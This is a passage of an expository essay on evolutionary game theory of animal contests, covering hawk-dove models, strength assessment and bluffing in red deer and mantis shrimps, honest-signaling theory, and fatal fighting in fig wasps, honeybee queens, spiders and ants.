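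Both possession and merit seem to have mattered. Players who received the tokens by chance were less willing to fight for them than players who had earned them, but they were better at establishing a convention than players who received a color by chance. Players who earned only a color coordinated about as well as those who earned the tokens. Possessors were most aggressive in the Labor version, but players did not coordinate clearly better there than in the other two versions where they earned their position.

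This does not quite make possession an uncorrelated asymmetry. People often value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect, and they may feel more strongly about tokens they have worked for. If so, owners cared more than intruders did, although both had the same amount of money at stake. Owners would then resemble the crickets that became more aggressive after a few minutes in a shelter.

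The students had also grown up with laws and customs that protect property, and avoiding the word "property" would not have made them forget these. Fabbri and colleagues cite experiments in which young children defended their own possessions and respected those of others, which suggests that the tendency may be partly innate. But they acknowledge that their own experiment could not separate innate tendencies from learned ones.

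## Displays, assessment of strength and bluff

A difference in strength can also settle a contest if the animals can detect it. If an animal has a chance w of winning a fight, then with V = 4 and C = 10 the fight is worth 4w − 10(1 − w) to it. Retreating is worth 0, so fighting is better only if w is above 10/14, or about 71%. An animal that knows it will probably lose should therefore retreat, and the stronger animal then wins without risk.

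Geoffrey Parker argued in 1974 that the harmless phase of a contest shows animals which of them would win a dangerous fight. According to Leimar and McNamara, he accepted that animals might display first and fight dangerously only in reply to an attack, as a Retaliator does, but he thought behavior such as pushing would evolve to provide this information. Contests would then escalate mainly when the two animals were too evenly matched for a harmless test to show which would win.

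Assessments of strength do not have to be accurate to reduce fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a population in which half the animals are large, half are small, and a large one always beats a small one. Each animal judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size, and a third of these judgments are wrong, though it never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one. Escalating against opponents that look smaller and giving way to those that look larger is stable for any C between about a fifth of V and 18 times V. With V = 4 and C = 10, animals should also escalate 4% of the time against opponents that look equal. Both animals then escalate in only about 2% of contests, compared with 16% in the original hawk-dove game.

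### Learning from the contest itself

Sometimes animals can find out which is stronger only by competing. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads in a series of rounds for a prize of V = 10. The stronger ram wins each round with a fixed probability. The loser of the first round suffers damage of 1, and the damage doubles each round, to 16 in the fifth. After losing a round, a ram decides whether to go on, and its strategy is the earliest round in which a loss makes it leave. The average payoffs in the table follow from their figures.

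| Chance that the stronger ram wins a round | Stable behavior | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% leave after any loss, 72% only from the fourth round on | 0.3 |
| 70–80% | All leave on losing the third round | 1.5 |
| 85–90% | All leave on losing the second round | 3.5 |
| 95–100% | All leave on losing the first round | 4.5 |

If the stronger ram always wins, both rams can predict the rest of the contest after one round. If each round is a coin toss, the result of one doesn't help them predict the next, and the contest becomes much like a war of attrition. Two persistent rams then lose 15 between them over a prize worth 10. Parker and Rubenstein reached a similar conclusion for contests in which animals incur losses to learn their roles. Selection favors short contests when each round is informative, the animals differ greatly in strength, and losses are large relative to the prize.

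The rams in this example judge only by the last round, but an animal could learn more by remembering all of them. In the sequential assessment game, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar introduced in 1983, each round gives an animal a noisy observation of how its own fighting ability compares with its opponent's. The animal averages its observations so far and leaves if the average falls below a threshold. Otherwise it stays for another round, which lowers its fitness but gives it another observation. The threshold starts very low, since one bad round may be chance, and rises as the estimate becomes more reliable.

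A simplified version shows why evenly matched animals fight longest. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so that the average of n observations has a standard error of 1/√n, and an animal leaves when its average is two standard errors below zero. An animal that is weaker by 1 typically leaves after about 4 rounds, one weaker by 0.5 after about 16, and one weaker by 0.25 after about 64. The stronger animal may leave first if errors make it seem weaker. In the full model, the stable thresholds depend on the value of the prize, the fitness lost per round and the size of the errors.

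Leimar and McNamara report that the model agreed qualitatively with experiments on males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala*. Contests began with displays that were not very costly or informative, and longer contests between fish of similar fighting ability progressed to costlier, more informative behavior. But contests in some other species have no clear phases, and Leimar and McNamara acknowledge that game theorists have not settled when and why phases occur.

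### Red deer

The best-known example of assessment comes from red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. During the autumn rut, stags roar several times a minute, day and night. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon observed them over four breeding seasons, played recorded roars to them, and concluded in 1979 that stags use roaring contests to judge each other's fighting ability when neither is obviously larger. If roaring doesn't settle the matter, the stags may walk side by side (a "parallel walk"), which displays their size and condition. If neither leaves, they may lock antlers and push.

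Roaring indicates a stag's fighting ability because it is exhausting. Stags do not feed during the rut, and as they tire, their roars become quieter and less frequent. In Sridhar's interview *Revisiting Clutton-Brock and Albon 1979* (2020), Clutton-Brock explained that a fight is a pushing match, so strength and muscle condition limit both how well a stag fights and how long it can keep roaring.

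The stags have good reason to avoid fights. Clutton-Brock (1982) reports in *The Functions of Antlers* that up to 6% of rutting stags on Rum were permanently injured each year, and about 25% showed some damage, including broken antlers. At 6% a year, a stag that ruts for five years has a 27% chance of permanent injury. In two samples of Russian red deer, the rut accounted for 13% and 29% of adult male deaths. Even among mule deer, whose restraint had impressed Maynard Smith and Price, 19% of 21 mature bucks were wounded in a single season. Fighting between deer is therefore more harmful than the idea of a "limited war" suggests.

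*The logical stag* (Clutton-Brock et al., 1979) found that stags tended to avoid rivals they were unlikely to beat, and fought most often and most intensely where they had most to gain, as we would expect if they were assessing each other. Displays may not come before fights in all deer, however. *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer* (2003) found that parallel walks in fallow deer often follow a fight, and that the eventual loser is more likely to start the walk. These walks may have more to do with ending a fight than with avoiding one.

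### Weapons as displays

If animals can settle contests by assessing each other, we might expect selection to turn weapons into signals. Leimar and McNamara quote Douglas Emlen's summary that in many groups of animals, weapons start out small and very dangerous, like short, sharp horns or fangs, and later become larger, more complex and more likely to indicate a male's status to rivals. Horned animals then often butt or push each other in a controlled way instead of stabbing. Weapons have not changed in this way in species where they evolved to kill.

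Clutton-Brock found no good evidence that stags judge each other by their antlers. On Rum, stags did not consistently avoid rivals with larger antlers. Studies that linked antler size to rank had often compared animals of different ages, and larger stags have heavier antlers anyway. When Suttie removed the antlers of every stag in a group, their ranks did not change. Antler size would also be a poor guide to fighting ability late in the rut, when a stag's fighting ability declines but his antlers stay the same size.

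Clutton-Brock thought that the branching shape of antlers is useful in combat, because the points help a stag grip and twist its opponent and catch blows that a single spike would let through. A large, elaborate weapon can therefore evolve because it works well in a pushing match. Red deer antlers are better evidence for the part of Emlen's summary about controlled fighting than for the part about display.

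### Do animals really assess their opponents?

An animal might also give up without knowing anything about its opponent. In self-assessment, an animal continues until its own costs reach a limit, which is higher for stronger animals. In mutual assessment, it compares itself with its opponent and leaves when it judges itself weaker. The weaker animal tends to leave first in either case, so biologists can't tell the two apart from who wins.

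Contest length gives a better test. Under self-assessment, contests should last longer when the loser is stronger, regardless of the winner's strength. Under mutual assessment, contests should also be shorter when the winner is stronger, because the loser notices sooner that it is outmatched. But a strong winner could also shorten the contest by inflicting damage faster, so that the loser reaches its own limit sooner without comparing itself to the winner.

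Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined 80 such correlations from 36 species. They expected mutual assessment in species that fight with weapons, because a loser that relies on self-assessment always fights to its limit, and the harm should add up over a lifetime of dangerous fights. Species with less harmful contests could more easily rely on self-assessment.

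They found nearly the opposite. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, contests lasted longer on average when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect. This is the pattern that self-assessment predicts. Of the other 14 species, five seemed to use self-assessment, five seemed to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons evolve where losers have little chance of reproducing, so an animal gains little by leaving a fight it will probably lose. Theorists had already made a similar prediction, summarized by Moore (2008), that animals will ignore their opponent's strength when they risk a great deal for a resource of great future value. Massote and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and biologists lack suitable comparisons of winners' and losers' lifetime reproductive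 success.

The result also doesn't rule out assessment before a fight. If weak animals leave after hearing a rival roar, the remaining fights will mostly be between similar animals, and we can learn little about the earlier assessment from how long they last. Massote and colleagues cite species that use mutual assessment while displaying and switch to self-assessment once they fight with weapons. In such species, Parker could be right about the harmless phase even if the dangerous phase is a test of endurance.

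Most of this work concerns two animals at a time. In *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment*, Green, Kelley and Caves (2025) placed male swordtail fish in a tank with a female and showed them two animated rivals on screens. How long a male spent near the larger rival depended mainly on the average size of both rivals. His own size, or his size relative to the larger rival, predicted it less well. Animated fish cannot fight back, so the result may reflect which rivals a male approaches more than when he gives up.

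### Bluffing about strength

When animals assess their opponents' strength, weak animals can benefit from looking strong. A mane or crest may make an animal look larger while taking fewer resources than growing. Maynard Smith and Parker modeled contests in which animals can't detect such a bluff without fighting, and the animal that is actually larger always wins a fight. Animals escalate against opponents that look smaller, retreat from those that look larger, and escalate with probability V/C against those that look equal.

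Suppose a mutant looks one size class larger than it is. It may base its behavior on its real size or on its apparent size. With V = 4 and C = 10, the average payoffs are:

| Real size compared with the opponent | Honest animal | Bluffer that acts on its real size | Bluffer that acts on its apparent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Smaller | 0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

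Both bluffers do at least as well as an honest animal against every opponent, so bluff spreads. Maynard Smith and Parker joked that evolution might continue until the animals were "all mane and nobody." The bluffer that acts on its real size never fights, because it escalates only against opponents that will retreat. It can invade whenever C is greater than V.

The ability to see through the bluff should stop this, but it doesn't always benefit an animal in a population where everyone else judges by appearance. The animal gains when it and its opponent look equal but aren't, because it knows which would win. It loses when they look different but are equal, because it treats the opponent as its equal when appearances would have settled the contest. If these two situations are equally common, the ability spreads only when C is less than 2V. With V = 4 and C = 10 it would not spread, so a population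 could go on respecting manes even if some members could see through them. Once judging by real size is common, however, it is stable.

Mantis shrimps sometimes bluff because they have no other defense. Like other crustaceans, they shed their shells to grow and are too soft to fight for a while afterward. Eldridge Adams and Roy Caldwell reported in 1990 that newly molted mantis shrimps still threaten intruders. Hurd (2010) notes in *Honest Signaling* that a newly molted arthropod waving its large claw risks serious damage to the claw if its opponent attacks.

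Intruders may do best to heed these threats even if some are bluffs. If bluffers would run from an attack and the rest would fight as equals, the calculation is the same as for an intruder facing an owner that might run. With V = 4 and C = 10, attacking is worthwhile only if more than 43% of threatening animals are bluffing. Each mantis shrimp is soft for only part of its life, so the share of bluffers can stay below this limit even if every shrimp bluffs when soft. Hurd compares this to a city where 5% of twenty-dollar bills are counterfeit. People would still accept the bills, but would treat each one as worth $19.

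More dangerous weapons allow more bluffing. If C is 20, the limit rises to 67%, so most threats could be empty and intruders would still do better to leave. This agrees with the more general claim in *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) that animals can keep using and responding to a signal that is not honest even on average.

### Can an animal announce what it will do?

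Intentions seem even easier to fake than size. Suppose an animal in a war of attrition could announce how much it was prepared to spend. If it truthfully announced 3, an opponent willing to spend slightly more would know it could win. If it announced 10 and its opponent believed it, it would win whatever its real limit was. Every animal would therefore announce a high limit, and opponents would stop paying attention. Maynard Smith and others concluded that signals of intent could not be evolutionarily stable. (An animal that truly could not back down would gain by making this known, but it would have to be believable.)

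Peter Caryl tested this idea in 1979 against published observations of birds. According to Hurd's review, Caryl found that few threat displays preceded an attack more than half the time, and some were as likely to precede a retreat as an attack. Researchers who reexamined the evidence in the early 2000s found that threats consistently predict escalation, though not very well. Leimar and McNamara add that more motivated birds tend to use stronger threats. So birds reveal something about their intentions, contrary to the simple argument.

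Enquist explained in 1985 how this could be stable. An animal that falsely signals high motivation may provoke an attack from an opponent that really is highly motivated. His model also applies to signals of strength, and Hurd (1997) gives an easy-to-follow version in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*

Half the animals are strong and half are weak, and each knows only its own strength. The two animals in a contest signal at the same moment, each showing either A or B. Neither signal in itself lowers an animal's fitness. Strong animals show A and weak ones show B. If the signals match, both animals attack at once. If they differ, the animal that showed B flees, and the one that showed A gives it time to do so before attacking.

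Suppose V = 4 and a fight between equals lowers each animal's fitness by 1. An honest weak animal flees from strong opponents and gets 0. Against weak opponents it wins half its fights and gets an average of 2 − 1 = 1. Its average across all opponents is 0.5. If it shows A instead, weak opponents flee and it gets 4, but strong opponents treat it as an equal and attack immediately. If such an attack lowers its fitness by c, the bluffer averages (4 − c)/2, so bluffing fails whenever c exceeds 3.

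Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how often the bluffer meets a strong opponent. If only 20% of animals were strong, a bluffer would have to lose more than 12 from an attack for bluffing to be unprofitable. A population with few strong or highly motivated animals should therefore contain more false threats.

Enquist's reply and the original argument can both be right, because they concern different kinds of contest. In a pure war of attrition, neither animal attacks, so an animal loses nothing by exaggerating. When opponents can attack, exaggerating may provoke a fight that an honest animal would have avoided. Real contests often allow both waiting and attack, which may be why threats are informative but unreliable. This doesn't explain why some birds have so many different threats, or why long sequences of threats need not build up to an attack.

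### Costs, handicaps and trade-offs

Making a signal in Enquist's model does not itself reduce an animal's fitness, which conflicts with a once-dominant theory of honest signaling. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a signal is believable because it is wasteful. Under this handicap principle, a peacock's train shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow and carry it. Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that many biologists took as proof of the principle.

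Hurd's 1997 model shows that the handicap principle can fail in contests. If the signal of strength becomes costly enough, strong animals stop using it. They can win by force anyway, so they gain less than weak animals do from avoiding a fight. In the remaining stable arrangement, strong animals use the cost-free signal and weak animals use the costly one, the reverse of what the principle predicts.

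Számadó and colleagues argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle, and that Grafen's model never supported it. They think signals are honest because of trade-offs. Honesty requires that these trade-offs differ between animals, so that weaker animals would lose more than they gained by exaggerating.

In Grafen's model, a male's fitness is his mating success multiplied by his chance of survival, qᵃ, where q is his quality and a is the intensity of his signal. Suppose that q is 0.7 for a strong male and 0.5 for a weak one, and that raising a from 1 to 2 increases mating success by 60%. The strong male's survival falls from 70% to 49%, but the extra matings outweigh this loss and his fitness rises by 12%. The weak male's survival falls from 50% to 25%, and his fitness drops by 20%. The weak male therefore does better to signal less, even though a stronger signal would increase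 his matings by the same percentage.

Part of this dispute is about terminology. Many researchers already use "costly signaling" to mean that lying would be costly, whether or not honest animals bear any cost. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, distinguish such signals from indices, which an animal cannot fake. Számadó and colleagues reply that indices depend on trade-offs too. Unlike Zahavi's theory, theirs predicts that a cost-free signal will be honest if exaggerating brings a worse trade-off for weak animals, and that a costly signal will be unreliable if the trade-off is the same for all animals.

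Clutton-Brock, who never thought of roaring as a handicap, told Sridhar that a stag's condition limits how much it can roar. That would make roaring an index, but a trade-off may describe it equally well. A tired stag could perhaps roar faster for a few minutes, but it would have less strength left if its rival decided to fight.

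## When selection favors fighting to the death

The models so far treat C, the cost of serious injury, as a fixed number. But an injury affects selection only through the offspring it prevents the animal from having. If an animal was never going to breed again, its C would be zero however bad the wound. C can therefore differ greatly between animals that fight with the same weapons.

### Two changes that make Hawk stable

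Maynard Smith and Price noted that very large changes to their simulation would make Hawk an ESS. One such change was raising the chance that a dangerous move seriously injures the opponent from 0.10 to 0.90, which rewards what they called a "pre-emptive strike." Suppose two Hawks take turns striking, and each blow has a chance s of ending the fight. The Hawk that strikes first wins with probability 1/(2 − s), which is 53% when s is 0.10 and 91% when s is 0.90. A Retaliator always lets a Hawk strike first, so when s is 0.90 it would win only 9% of its fights against Hawks. With the 1973 scoring, it would average about −84 in those fights, while Hawks would average about −10 against each other.

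This result seems to require that animals can't escape the first blow. A Mouse that could retreat unhurt would score 19.5 in a population of Hawks, as in the original simulation, so Hawk would not be stable. Maynard Smith and Price thought that species with such a large first-strike advantage were probably rare, because kin selection would oppose excessively dangerous weapons.

The other change was to score retreating unhurt as low as serious injury. Maynard Smith and Price originally gave 60 for winning, 0 for retreating unhurt and −100 for serious injury, to represent a species whose males have more than one chance to mate. Scoring retreat at −100 as well represents an animal that has a single battle in its life and whose reproduction depends entirely on the result. For a long-lived species with many chances to mate, they suggested a score of −500 for injury.

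We can convert these scores to V and C by measuring them relative to the score for retreating. The last column gives the stable share of Hawks in the simple hawk-dove game, which leaves out the simulation's small adjustments for time and scratches.

| Opportunities to mate | V | C | Stable share of Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 60 | 500 | 12% |
| More than one | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Only this one | 160 | 0 | 100% |

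The injury is equally severe in the last two rows. C falls from 100 to 0 only because retreating no longer gives the animal any chance to reproduce later.

### The future an animal stands to lose

*The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) made this definition of C explicit. The cost of fighting and losing is the reproductive success an animal could expect if it retreated, minus what it could expect after losing the fight. If losers die, the second term is zero, so C = 10 means that the animal can expect ten more offspring if it retreats. An old animal that can expect only two has a C of 2. If V is 4, a fight with an equal is worth (4 − 2)/2 = 1 to the old animal, so it does better to fight than to retreat.

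A short future also makes weak animals willing to fight. An animal with a chance w of winning does better by fighting than by retreating when w is greater than C/(V + C). With V = 4, it needs a 71% chance of winning when C is 10, but only 33% when C is 2. An animal with no future should fight if it has any chance of winning, so it has no reason to assess its opponent.

Such an animal's threat is believable without a commitment because fighting is already its best choice when it has to act on the threat. In Schelling's terms, the threat is only a warning.

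This definition makes C very hard to measure, because one would have to know how winners and losers fare for the rest of their lives. Grafen acknowledged the difficulty but saw no way around it. He named Parker and Thompson's work on dung flies as an attempt to measure costs and benefits that apparently overlooked this point.

In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Enquist and Leimar added the risk of death to their sequential assessment game, so a fight can end when one animal gives up or is killed. An animal still learns more about its relative strength with each round, but each round may now kill it. They found that the balance between the value of the resource and the value of the animal's future was an important influence on fighting.

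Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, give Enquist and Leimar's condition for fatal fighting. If F is the value of an animal's future outside the contest and r is its relatedness to its opponent, fatal fighting can arise when

F/V < 1 − r

For selection to favor fighting to the death between unrelated animals, the future, F, must be worth less than the prize, V. The hawk-dove game gives the same condition, V > C, if losers die, because the cost of losing, C, is then F. For full siblings (relatedness 0.5), the future must be worth less than half the prize. But if F is zero, the condition holds for any relatives except clones, so kinship alone need not prevent fatal fights between animals that have no other chance to breed.

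### Honeybee queens

Honeybee queens often have almost no future if they lose a duel. A colony reproduces when its old queen leaves with a swarm of workers. The colony left behind raises several daughter queens, but in the end only one can keep the nest. *Three mechanisms of queen elimination in swarming honey bee colonies* (Gilley and Tarpy, 2005) lists duels and the destruction of unemerged queens among the ways the number falls to one. According to figures in *Self Assessment in Insects* (Dietemann, Zheng and colleagues, 2008), 44% of queens are destroyed before they emerge, and 36% of newly emerged queens die in duels.

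Dietemann and colleagues put three unrelated queens in each of three observation hives. Fights began after an average of 26 minutes, usually at the first contact, and only one queen survived in each hive. In three other hives, all the queens had lost two-thirds of one mandible. Queens use their mandibles to hold an opponent while stinging it. These queens did not fight during five days of observation. Two died in one hive, probably because of handling. In hives with one intact queen and two disabled ones, the intact queen started at least four of the six fights. The disabled queens fought back once attacked, but none of the queens died.

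The peaceful hives seem to contradict the theory, which predicts that a queen with no future will fight however weak she is. Dietemann and colleagues suggest that a weak queen has something to lose. If the colony is still large after the first swarm leaves, a second swarm may leave with one of the young queens. Such a swarm will probably fail to found a colony, but a disabled queen may be even less likely to win a duel. This explanation would fit the theory, but the experiment used only nine hives and did not show that weak queens leave with swarms.

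### Fig wasps, nematodes and spiders

Fig wasps allow a better test because the number of available mates varies greatly between species. In many of these species, wingless males mate inside the fig where they grew up, before the winged females leave. Some males have mandibles that can cut off a rival's legs or head.

Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison of 25 fig wasp species, in which males injured each other more severely in species where fewer females emerged in a fig. The average number of females per fig ranged from about 2 to 575, and the share of males with life-threatening injuries ranged from less than 1% to 48%. A male that gives up a female may lose half of all the matings he could ever have if the fig contains two females, but he loses almost nothing by looking for another if it contains 500.

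Relatedness made no detectable difference to the injuries. William Hamilton had expected closely related males to fight less, but all the males in a fig compete for the same females. If a male spares his brother, the brother mostly takes matings from other males in the fig, who may also be brothers. The formulas for Hawks among relatives, however, assume that a spared relative's extra offspring don't displace those of other relatives.

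Even among fig wasps, many losers survive. For *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp*, Moore, Obbard and colleagues (2008) cut open figs and watched the males fight. In a species of *Sycoscapter*, 18 fights lasted an average of 27 seconds. Thirteen losers were injured, but no winners were. Males did not seem to assess each other. The loser fought until it reached a limit, which was higher for larger males, and then retreated.

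Males of the other species, from the genus *Philotrypesis*, seemed to choose weaker opponents. In the 27 fights in figs with other males present, opponents differed more in size than pairs picked at random from the same figs. Moore and colleagues concluded that males attack weaker rivals to remove them from later competition for mates. Only six of the 36 fights they saw in this species were over an identifiable chance to mate, although the share was also low in *Sycoscapter*, at five of 18. If they are right, the winner benefits from the loser's death itself, whereas in the hawk-dove game and the sequential assessment game, a winner gains nothing by killing an opponent that is ready to leave.

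Males of the same species can also differ in how much they gain from killing a rival. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* is about worms that breed inside insects. Males that invade a new insect meet few rivals and may monopolize the females. Males of later generations, born inside that insect, meet many rivals, including their brothers, and gain less from killing any one of them. As the title indicates, how a male developed affects whether he fights to the death.

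Bowl and doily spiders provide the closest test of Enquist and Leimar's model. Austad, in *Competitive Mate Foraging in the Bowl and Doily Spider*, reports that adult males rarely if ever eat, so eggs to fertilize are the only resource that matters to them. To find out which male fertilized the eggs, Austad sterilized some males with X-rays and let females mate with one normal and one sterile male. The first male fertilized essentially all the eggs, even if a second replaced him immediately afterward. A male therefore gains a great deal by mating with an unmated female and very little by mating with one that has already mated.

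Females' webs are also hard to find, so a male that gives one up may not reach another. Leimar and McNamara report that researchers successfully fitted a version of the sequential assessment game that includes dangerous fighting to contests between these males. The model predicted whether a contest would end in a fatal injury or in one male giving up. Fitting a model's parameters to observed fights is an easier test than forecasting new ones, but few models of animal contests have been tested this closely against actual deaths.

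### Why non-owners may not respect ownership

Grafen used the same definition of C to argue against Bourgeois, the strategy of fighting as owner and retreating as intruder. In a population that respects ownership, owners keep their territories for a long time, so a territory is worth more. An animal without one can breed only if it finds a vacancy, so if vacancies are rare, it has little future reproduction to lose by fighting. Respect for ownership therefore raises V and lowers C, but Bourgeois is an ESS only when V is less than C. If there are no vacancies at all, an intruder has no future reproduction to lose, so C is zero.

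Lowering C in the Bourgeois game shows the effect. The table gives the average payoffs in a population of Bourgeois, with V fixed at 4.

| C | An intruder that attacks | Hawk, as owner and intruder | Bourgeois, as owner and intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Once C falls below V, Hawks do better than Bourgeois and spread.

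We can also relate C directly to vacancies. Suppose the loser of a fight dies, and an animal that retreats has a chance v of later finding an equally good empty territory. An intruder then breeds with probability w if it attacks and v if it retreats, so it should attack whenever w is greater than v. The territory's value makes no difference. If the two sides are evenly matched, intruders should respect ownership only if they have more than an even chance of finding a vacancy. In the running example, they have a 71% chance.

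Even if owners are stronger and win 90% of fights, intruders should attack when their chance of finding a vacancy is below 10%. Grafen concluded that under these conditions owners have to fight for their territories and cannot keep them just by displaying their superior strength.

The argument holds only if territories last for some time, animals can't breed without one, and vacancies are rare. According to Grafen, speckled wood butterflies probably meet none of these conditions. A sunspot may disappear within two hours, new ones keep forming, and males can probably mate elsewhere. The Bourgeois strategy could therefore be stable for them, although later experiments suggested that they don't use it.

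Grafen extended the argument to what he called divisive asymmetries. An asymmetry is divisive if respecting it would make some individuals lose every contest from some point in their lives onward. Adult size is an example, because the smallest adult would always lose. If only winners breed, that adult gains nothing by conceding. Grafen called the resulting readiness to fight the desperado effect.

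Under a rule that older animals win, a young animal has a reason to wait, because it will eventually be old and fighting now risks the offspring it could have later. The reverse rule, that younger animals win, would not be stable, because an old animal would never win again and would have nothing to lose by fighting.

It follows that conventions settle minor disputes better than vital ones. Maynard Smith had cited male lions that respect each other's possession of a female in heat. Mating is vital to a lion, but each dispute concerns only one female, and a male that gives way can expect to meet others. Grafen expected serious fighting, even at the risk of death, over a territory that an animal might hold for the rest of its life.

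Owners could still appear to win nearly every dispute. An animal looking for a vacancy has to provoke owners into showing themselves, and one that has decided to fight may test several owners to find the weakest. An observer would see many intruders leave quickly and only one real fight. Grafen therefore distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners, who may be stronger than the intruders.

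Kokko and colleagues replied that desperation affects both sides. An owner that gives up its territory becomes a desperate non-owner, so the argument doesn't explain why owners and non-owners should behave differently. Fighting also reduces the number of non-owners, which gives the survivors more to lose and helps explain why respect for ownership often evolved in their model. Continued fighting, which is closer to what Grafen would expect, was stable when non-owners died quickly and rarely came across territories, while owners lived long.

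### Ant queens that give way

The Mediterranean ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* seems to break Grafen's rule. A colony that loses its queen raises a few replacements, full sisters that emerge about two weeks apart, and only one can inherit the colony. The later-born queens have almost no other chance to breed, so birth order is a divisive asymmetry. Yet Cronin and Monnin report that later-born queens apparently give way to the first without a fight and are eventually killed by workers. In their paper, *Bourgeois queens and high stakes games in the ant Aphaenogaster senilis*, the first queen to emerge prevailed in 76% of 50 groups.

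Cronin and Monnin explain this by adding the possibility that a fight kills both queens. Full sisters in this species have a relatedness of 0.75, so if the younger queen gives way and her sister inherits the colony, the younger queen gets 0.75V. If she fights an equally strong sister and one of them survives, she has an even chance of getting V or 0.75V, an average of 0.875V. With a chance d that both die, fighting is worth 0.875V(1 − d), so giving way is better when d is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. For unrelated queens, giving way is worth nothing, so fighting is better unless it is certain to kill both.

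Queens of several other ant species start nests together and are usually unrelated, and they do fight to the death, as the model predicts. In the *Aphaenogaster* experiment, both queens died on the same day in two groups besides the 50, so the danger that a fight will kill both is probably real. But we can't tell from those groups how often an unrestrained fight would do so.

The model does not easily explain another result. It predicts that a younger queen should attack if she is much stronger than her older sister, because the fight is unlikely to kill both. Yet younger queens did not fight even when their older sister had lost a mandible and could not bite effectively. Cronin and Monnin suggest that sisters normally differ too little in strength for queens to have evolved the ability to judge it. They also allow that the older queen or the workers may manipulate the younger queen into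 giving way, which then need not benefit her.

### Is it retaliation or the future that limits fighting?

Leimar and McNamara conclude that dangerous contests occur in nature when animals have limited prospects of reproducing beyond the current dispute. They think the danger of fighting depends on how much of its future an animal puts at risk, and that threats of retaliation are not crucial. They regard the question of when to expect dangerous fighting as essentially resolved.

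The number of remaining opportunities to mate may explain why some species fight more dangerously than others, and the evidence supports this explanation. Male fig wasps and deer can both retaliate, so the ability to retaliate doesn't explain why the wasps kill each other more often. Honeybee queens and male spiders are weaker evidence because they are extreme cases, which biologists noticed partly because they kill each other. The comparison among fig wasp species is stronger because it includes peaceful species as well as violent ones.

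Still, a long future makes an animal cautious only if fighting could take that future away. In a population of Doves, an animal that expects ten more offspring risks none of them by attacking, because its opponents always run. Maynard Smith and Price gave both retaliation and future matings as reasons for restraint, and restraint in the hawk-dove game depends on both. C matters only if opponents fight back. Animals with a long future have the most to lose by fighting back, and selection on behavior after an attack has begun favors those that run.

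## Whether selection can produce committed fighters

If fleeing is the best response to an attack, an animal that others expect to fight regardless of the consequences should win without fighting. Maynard Smith and Price drew this conclusion from their 1973 simulation. If a few reckless animals fight everyone, the others benefit from recognizing and avoiding them. An animal then benefits from looking reckless even if it isn't.

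### When opponents can recognize a Hawk

Suppose first that no animal can fake the look of a Hawk. Flexible animals give way to any Hawk they recognize and share with each other, so with V = 4 they average 2 when they meet each other. A rare Hawk gets 4 from every contest, so Hawks spread until the losses from fighting each other cancel their advantage. With C = 10, this happens when Hawks make up V/C = 40% of the population, and both types then average 1.2. The original hawk-dove game gives the same figures, because a flexible animal that gives way to a Hawk gets the same payoff as a Dove that runs when attacked.

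Recognition matters more when the residents would otherwise fight back. A rare Hawk among Retaliators that can't recognize it averages −3 and disappears. If the Retaliators can recognize Hawks and yield to them, the same Hawk gets 4. Each Retaliator gains by yielding, since it gets 0 instead of −3 when it meets a Hawk. But once Hawks have spread, the average payoff is 1.2, down from 2 when no Retaliator yielded.

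The outcome is worse if flexible animals can't share. Suppose they play the hawk-dove mixture among themselves, each escalating 40% of the time, for an average payoff of 1.2. Hawks then rise to 48% of the population, and the population's average payoff falls to about 0.6.

Visible commitment can therefore invade a peaceful population, but if C is greater than V, clashes between committed animals stop it from taking over.

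### Feigned rage

Suppose some animals, called feigners, look like Hawks but run if an opponent really attacks. A feigner gets 4 against a flexible animal, 0 against a Hawk, and an average of 2 against another feigner, since one of the two must run first. A flexible animal gets 2 against its own kind and 0 against both Hawks and feigners. Feigners therefore replace flexible animals completely. The population ends up with 40% Hawks and 60% feigners. All of them look furious, so opponents can no longer use the look to tell which animals are committed.

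Maynard Smith and Price noted that the threat displays of some species resemble maniacal fury, and inferred that acting this way probably has some advantage. They also expected selection to favor animals that partly discount such displays and "call the bluff" of the pretenders. With V = 4 and C = 10, attacking a furious opponent is better than giving way if more than 43% of furious animals would run, the same threshold as for other bluffs. In the population of Hawks and feigners, 60% would run. An animal that attacked everyone would average 1.2, which is better than always giving way but no better than feigning.

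Under the definition in Khan's (2025) *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, a commitment must raise both the sender's relative payoff for carrying out an action and the receiver's expectation that the sender will do so. This helps to distinguish real rage from feigned rage, which changes only what the opponent expects. If nobody notices an animal's real rage, it changes only the animal's own motivation and leads to fights without deterring anyone.

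The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can both commit a person to a course of action and show others that commitment, if they are hard to fake. Khan discusses this argument for guilt and love, which may make a person trustworthy and show others that the person can be trusted. Cheating in secret while appearing cooperative takes effort and is risky, so it may be easier and safer to be cooperative. The same could be true of anger. But Khan doubts that words are hard to fake in this way, because people can lie about what they value.

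### Elephants in musth

Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal might benefit from being "maniacal in an easily recognisable way that could not be counterfeited." They gave musth, a state that adult male elephants enter periodically, as a possible example. During musth, glands at the temples secrete a dark brown fluid down the face, which other elephants can see and smell. They avoid a bull in musth, and he may keep a higher rank for some time after it ends.

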